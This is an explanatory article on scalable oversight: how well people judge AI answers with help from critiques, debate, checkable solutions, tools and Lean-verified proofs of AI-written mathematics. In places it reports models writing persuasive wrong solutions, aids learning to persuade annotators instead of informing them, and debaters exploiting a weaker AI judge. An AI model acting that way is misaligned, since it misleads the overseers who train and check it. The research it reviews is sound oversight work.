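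In an early experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who chatted with an unreliable model did better than either the model or people alone. But *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest, a strategy that would stop helping once the model knew everything they did.

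Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment. They gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the model's answer was right for exactly three of the four. Participants knew only that the model was right most of the time. They made a guess, questioned the model, and answered again, spending about seven minutes on each question.

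Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%. They would have done better by accepting everything it said. In the 192 cases where the model's answer was wrong, people got 72 right, or 37.5%. Their overall score implies that they kept about 82% of its right answers. With *m* as the model's accuracy, *k* as the share of right answers that people keep and *f* as the share of wrong answers that they fix,

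$$
\text{accuracy} = m\,k + (1 - m)\,f = 0.75 \times 0.82 + 0.25 \times 0.375 \approx 0.71
$$

If the same people judged a model that is right 95% of the time, they would score about 80%. If they still fixed 37.5% of its errors, they could reject no more than 2% of its right answers without scoring below the model alone. A meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which Recchia and colleagues cite, also found that when an AI system outperformed people, adding a person usually made the result worse.

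Besides accuracy, what matters for training is how much more often annotators accept right answers than wrong ones. An annotator who accepts every answer scores 75% but teaches the model nothing, because right and wrong answers earn the same reward. The people in this experiment accepted 82% of right answers and 62.5% of wrong ones. That gap of 19.5 percentage points gives about a fifth of the signal that a perfect judge would give, which is weak but better than nothing, provided the mistakes don't follow a pattern that the model can learn.

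Sandwiching will also stop working at some point, because there will be no better expert to hire. Leike suggests instead having an annotator or a model deliberately add flaws to an answer. The altered version is then almost certainly worse, even if nobody knows how good the original was, and a useful aid should help people identify it. It is difficult to make the planted flaws resemble natural ones. Leike also proposes training a model to insert flaws that are as subtle and as serious as possible.

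### Written critiques

A critique is a model's written account of what is wrong with an answer. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that annotators caught about 50% more flaws in summaries when they were shown critiques. Finding more flaws doesn't necessarily lead to a better verdict on the whole summary.

McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a critic for code in 2024. Contractors inserted bugs into ChatGPT's programs and described each one, which gave the critic known faults to find. It missed far fewer bugs than ChatGPT did, an improvement that Leike compares to using about 30 times more computing power in pretraining. However, the test bugs came from the same process as the training bugs, which favored the critic. The critic also reported bugs that weren't there, which could mislead an annotator into rejecting good code. Contractors working with the critic reported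 fewer of these nonexistent bugs than the critic did alone and caught about as many real ones.

Leike's team also tested whether the critic helped people tell working programs from faulty ones. The participants couldn't run the code or write tests. On average they did slightly better with the critic, but the difference could have been chance, and Leike called the result "a resounding 'maybe'". He expected a stronger model to make a better critic, and models have improved a great deal since then. The experiment still shows why a developer has to measure people's accuracy directly. Annotators clearly preferred this critic's comments to ChatGPT's, and the critic was clearly better at finding bugs, but neither result guaranteed that people would judge code more accurately.

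Showing people more of a model's reasoning can make them trust it too much. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) studied annotators who marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings with suggestions from a specialised AI model. The model was about as accurate as a person but raised many false alarms, and the annotators were generally poor at rejecting these. Suggestions swayed the annotators more when shown with a view of the model's workings.

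### Debate between models

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a person decides which is right. Its proponents hope that lies are harder to defend than to refute. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges make more mistakes in consultancy than in debate, often because the adviser obscures the relevant evidence and no opponent points this out.

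In the best-known success for debate, Khan and colleagues (2024) used questions about long stories that the debaters could read and quote but the judges couldn't see. Human judges answered 88% correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without help. An accurate quotation can settle the matter in that design, but annotators more often have the whole document and lack the skill to assess it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews several disappointing results. Short debates about long texts didn't help judges in 2022. When debaters had no private text, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

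Carro and colleagues then tested debate with non-expert judges and a recent model, Claude Opus 4.5. Two copies of the model argued about specialised scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about the subject, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed. The experiments involved 507 people in total. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

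| What judges had | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, with several judges voting | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| A debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The three gains from debate are statistically significant, but the low starting points make them look more impressive. Judges in the second row started at 41.3%, so ignoring their beliefs and guessing at random would have raised them to 50%, more than half of their improvement. Another group of judges started at 52.0% and reached a similar endpoint of 63.0% after a debate, though that gain was not significant after a correction for the number of tests. Discussing the debate with one another afterwards produced no further gain. The votes come from a reanalysis of the same judges' answers, so they aren't independent confirmation.

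Asking judges how confident they were helped identify the more reliable answers. Among judges who had seen a debate on the question they answered, 61.3% were right, compared with 75% of those who reported at least 85% confidence. Only 27.6% of judgements were that confident, so a developer who kept only those would pay for about 3.6 judgements per label and would probably lose many of the hardest questions.

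Recchia and colleagues tried something close to a one-turn debate. Half of their participants read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. These participants deferred to the model less and did better when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but the difference could be due to chance. Their confidence matched their accuracy less well than the others' did.

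These two experiments make debate the most promising aid for people who lack expertise, and better supported than a single persuasive adviser. But a lone judge who is right 58% of the time after a debate is a poor source of labels. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate worked best at a given difference in ability between judge and model, but every method worked less well as the supervised system grew stronger. Developers also can't safely use AI judges to predict how well people will judge. With the same debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while that of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

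### Smaller parts and clearer answers

Another approach is to split a task into parts that a person can check. A model could attach a page reference to every claim in a legal memo, so that a reviewer can compare one claim with one clause at a time. This works for claims in the memo but doesn't reveal a clause that the memo should have mentioned. The memo can also make a bad recommendation even if each claim is correct.

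Some theories of debate rely on the same idea. Two models narrow their disagreement to a single step, and the judge decides only that step. A dishonest debater can defeat this with a long argument in which every step looks plausible and the opponent can't find the flaw. Theorists have proposed ways to limit this problem. Carro and colleagues note that much of this research is still theoretical.

Developers can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check. Leike describes an experiment in which an "honest" model tried to solve school maths problems correctly, a "sneaky" model tried to write convincing wrong solutions, and a small verifier model learned to tell them apart. Both solvers earned rewards for persuading the verifier. As training went on, people who had 45 seconds to judge a solution became faster and more accurate. When the researchers trained a model only to be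 correct, people's accuracy fell.

The model that learned to write checkable solutions solved fewer problems than it could have. Leike attributes this to the design, which made the model think and explain in the same text, and suggests letting it work privately before writing a clear solution. Reasoning models now work in roughly that way, but a clear explanation written afterwards may not match how the model reached its answer.

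### Sources, tools and time

Annotators have to know how to use sources to benefit from them. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues let participants research GPT-4's long answers online, and one group also received research guidance from GPT-4. The guidance gave no overall advantage, and after their research both groups were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. In GPQA, people answering questions outside their own field also did little better than guessing, even though they could search the whole web.

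Money didn't help much either. In the first study, telling participants about a £6 bonus for good questioning had no significant effect on accuracy.

A tool helps more when it tests the answer directly. Running a program can expose a bug that an annotator would never find by reading, and Leike's team had to forbid running the code to keep their experiment difficult. But the annotator still has to choose an input that triggers the bug. The programmers in the 2024 study of misleading answers could write tests, yet they approved faulty programs that passed the few tests they thought of.

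### Shared blind spots and persuasion

The main objection to AI assistance is that an aid built from a similar model may miss the same errors. If neither model has learned that a drug is dangerous with grapefruit, the aid won't flag an answer that omits the warning. An aid trained on annotators' approval may also learn to persuade them instead of informing them, as the original model can.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* offers a way to measure the first risk. For each round of checking, it adds how often the check passes a false claim to how often the person carries out the check wrongly. If these rates are 20% and 10%, a false claim gets through at most 30% of the time. Three independent rounds would reduce that limit to 0.3³, or 2.7%, but it can remain at 30% if the same blind spot affects all three.

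Using different models should make the rounds more independent. Carro and colleagues found some support for this among AI judges. Panels of seven drawn from several models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% when they discussed a debate, while panels of seven copies of one model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may share many gaps. Planted flaws can reveal the gaps that someone thinks to test.

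Debate partly addresses the worry about persuasion, because each model can win by exposing the other's tricks. Khan and colleagues found that judges became less accurate with a stronger single adviser but more accurate with more persuasive debaters. Training may weaken this protection. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which debaters trained against a weaker AI judge improved its accuracy on maths but also learned to exploit it. Another study found that models exploited the reward less after debate training than after training with ordinary AI feedback. Neither result addresses cases where both debaters lack the same fact.

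A tool that isn't a language model avoids more of these problems. Mathematics has one.

### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of results, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Few people can assess even a small part of them. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 in his own field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal, computer-checked proof.

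Readers cannot tell from a manuscript's style whether it deserves attention. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, the mathematician Terence Tao explains that bad mathematicians used to also be bad writers, which warned readers to be careful. But AI can write a wrong proof that looks as convincing as a right one.

The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn research, reported that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction in the two that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal OpenAI audit with finding the mistake, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

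Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) points out that none of the three withdrawn papers had a proof written for the proof checker Lean. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to OpenAI's repository. The Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, later reported a figure of about 45% of the papers. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious, and is most concerned about the manuscripts without Lean proofs. Three withdrawals out of 722 can't be used to estimate the error rate, because nobody has checked the rest with equal care.

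For the results with Lean proofs, a program called the kernel checks that each step follows from basic logical axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written kernels in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. The kernel follows fixed rules, so confident prose has no effect on it. Length is also much less of an obstacle. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct about a day later.

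Lean checks only whether the proof establishes the statement at the top of the file. People still have to confirm that the statement matches the real problem, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) stresses. Suppose someone wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but writes "odd numbers" instead of "primes". Lean would accept a proof, because the altered statement is true and very easy to prove. The organisations that certified Alpöge's work therefore vouched for the statement as well as the proof.

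Checking a statement is usually far less work than checking an argument. An earlier OpenAI release in August had 249 pages of mathematics and a Lean certificate for each of its ten results, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). A mathematician who trusts the checker can concentrate on the statements the certificates are meant to prove. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) presents formal proof as a form of oversight for this reason, and argues that informal expert review won't keep up with AI-written arguments on its own.

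People also have to check that the readable paper matches the code. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, came with a paper and Lean code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two don't correspond. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but a mathematician who studies the paper is reading a different argument from the one Lean checked.

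Understanding a result is a separate task from verifying it. Alpöge admits that he doesn't yet fully understand parts of his own proof. Melissa Lee of Monash University described a colleague who couldn't follow OpenAI's manuscript on one of the colleague's favourite problems. With a Lean proof, that colleague could be confident that the result was true and still not know why.
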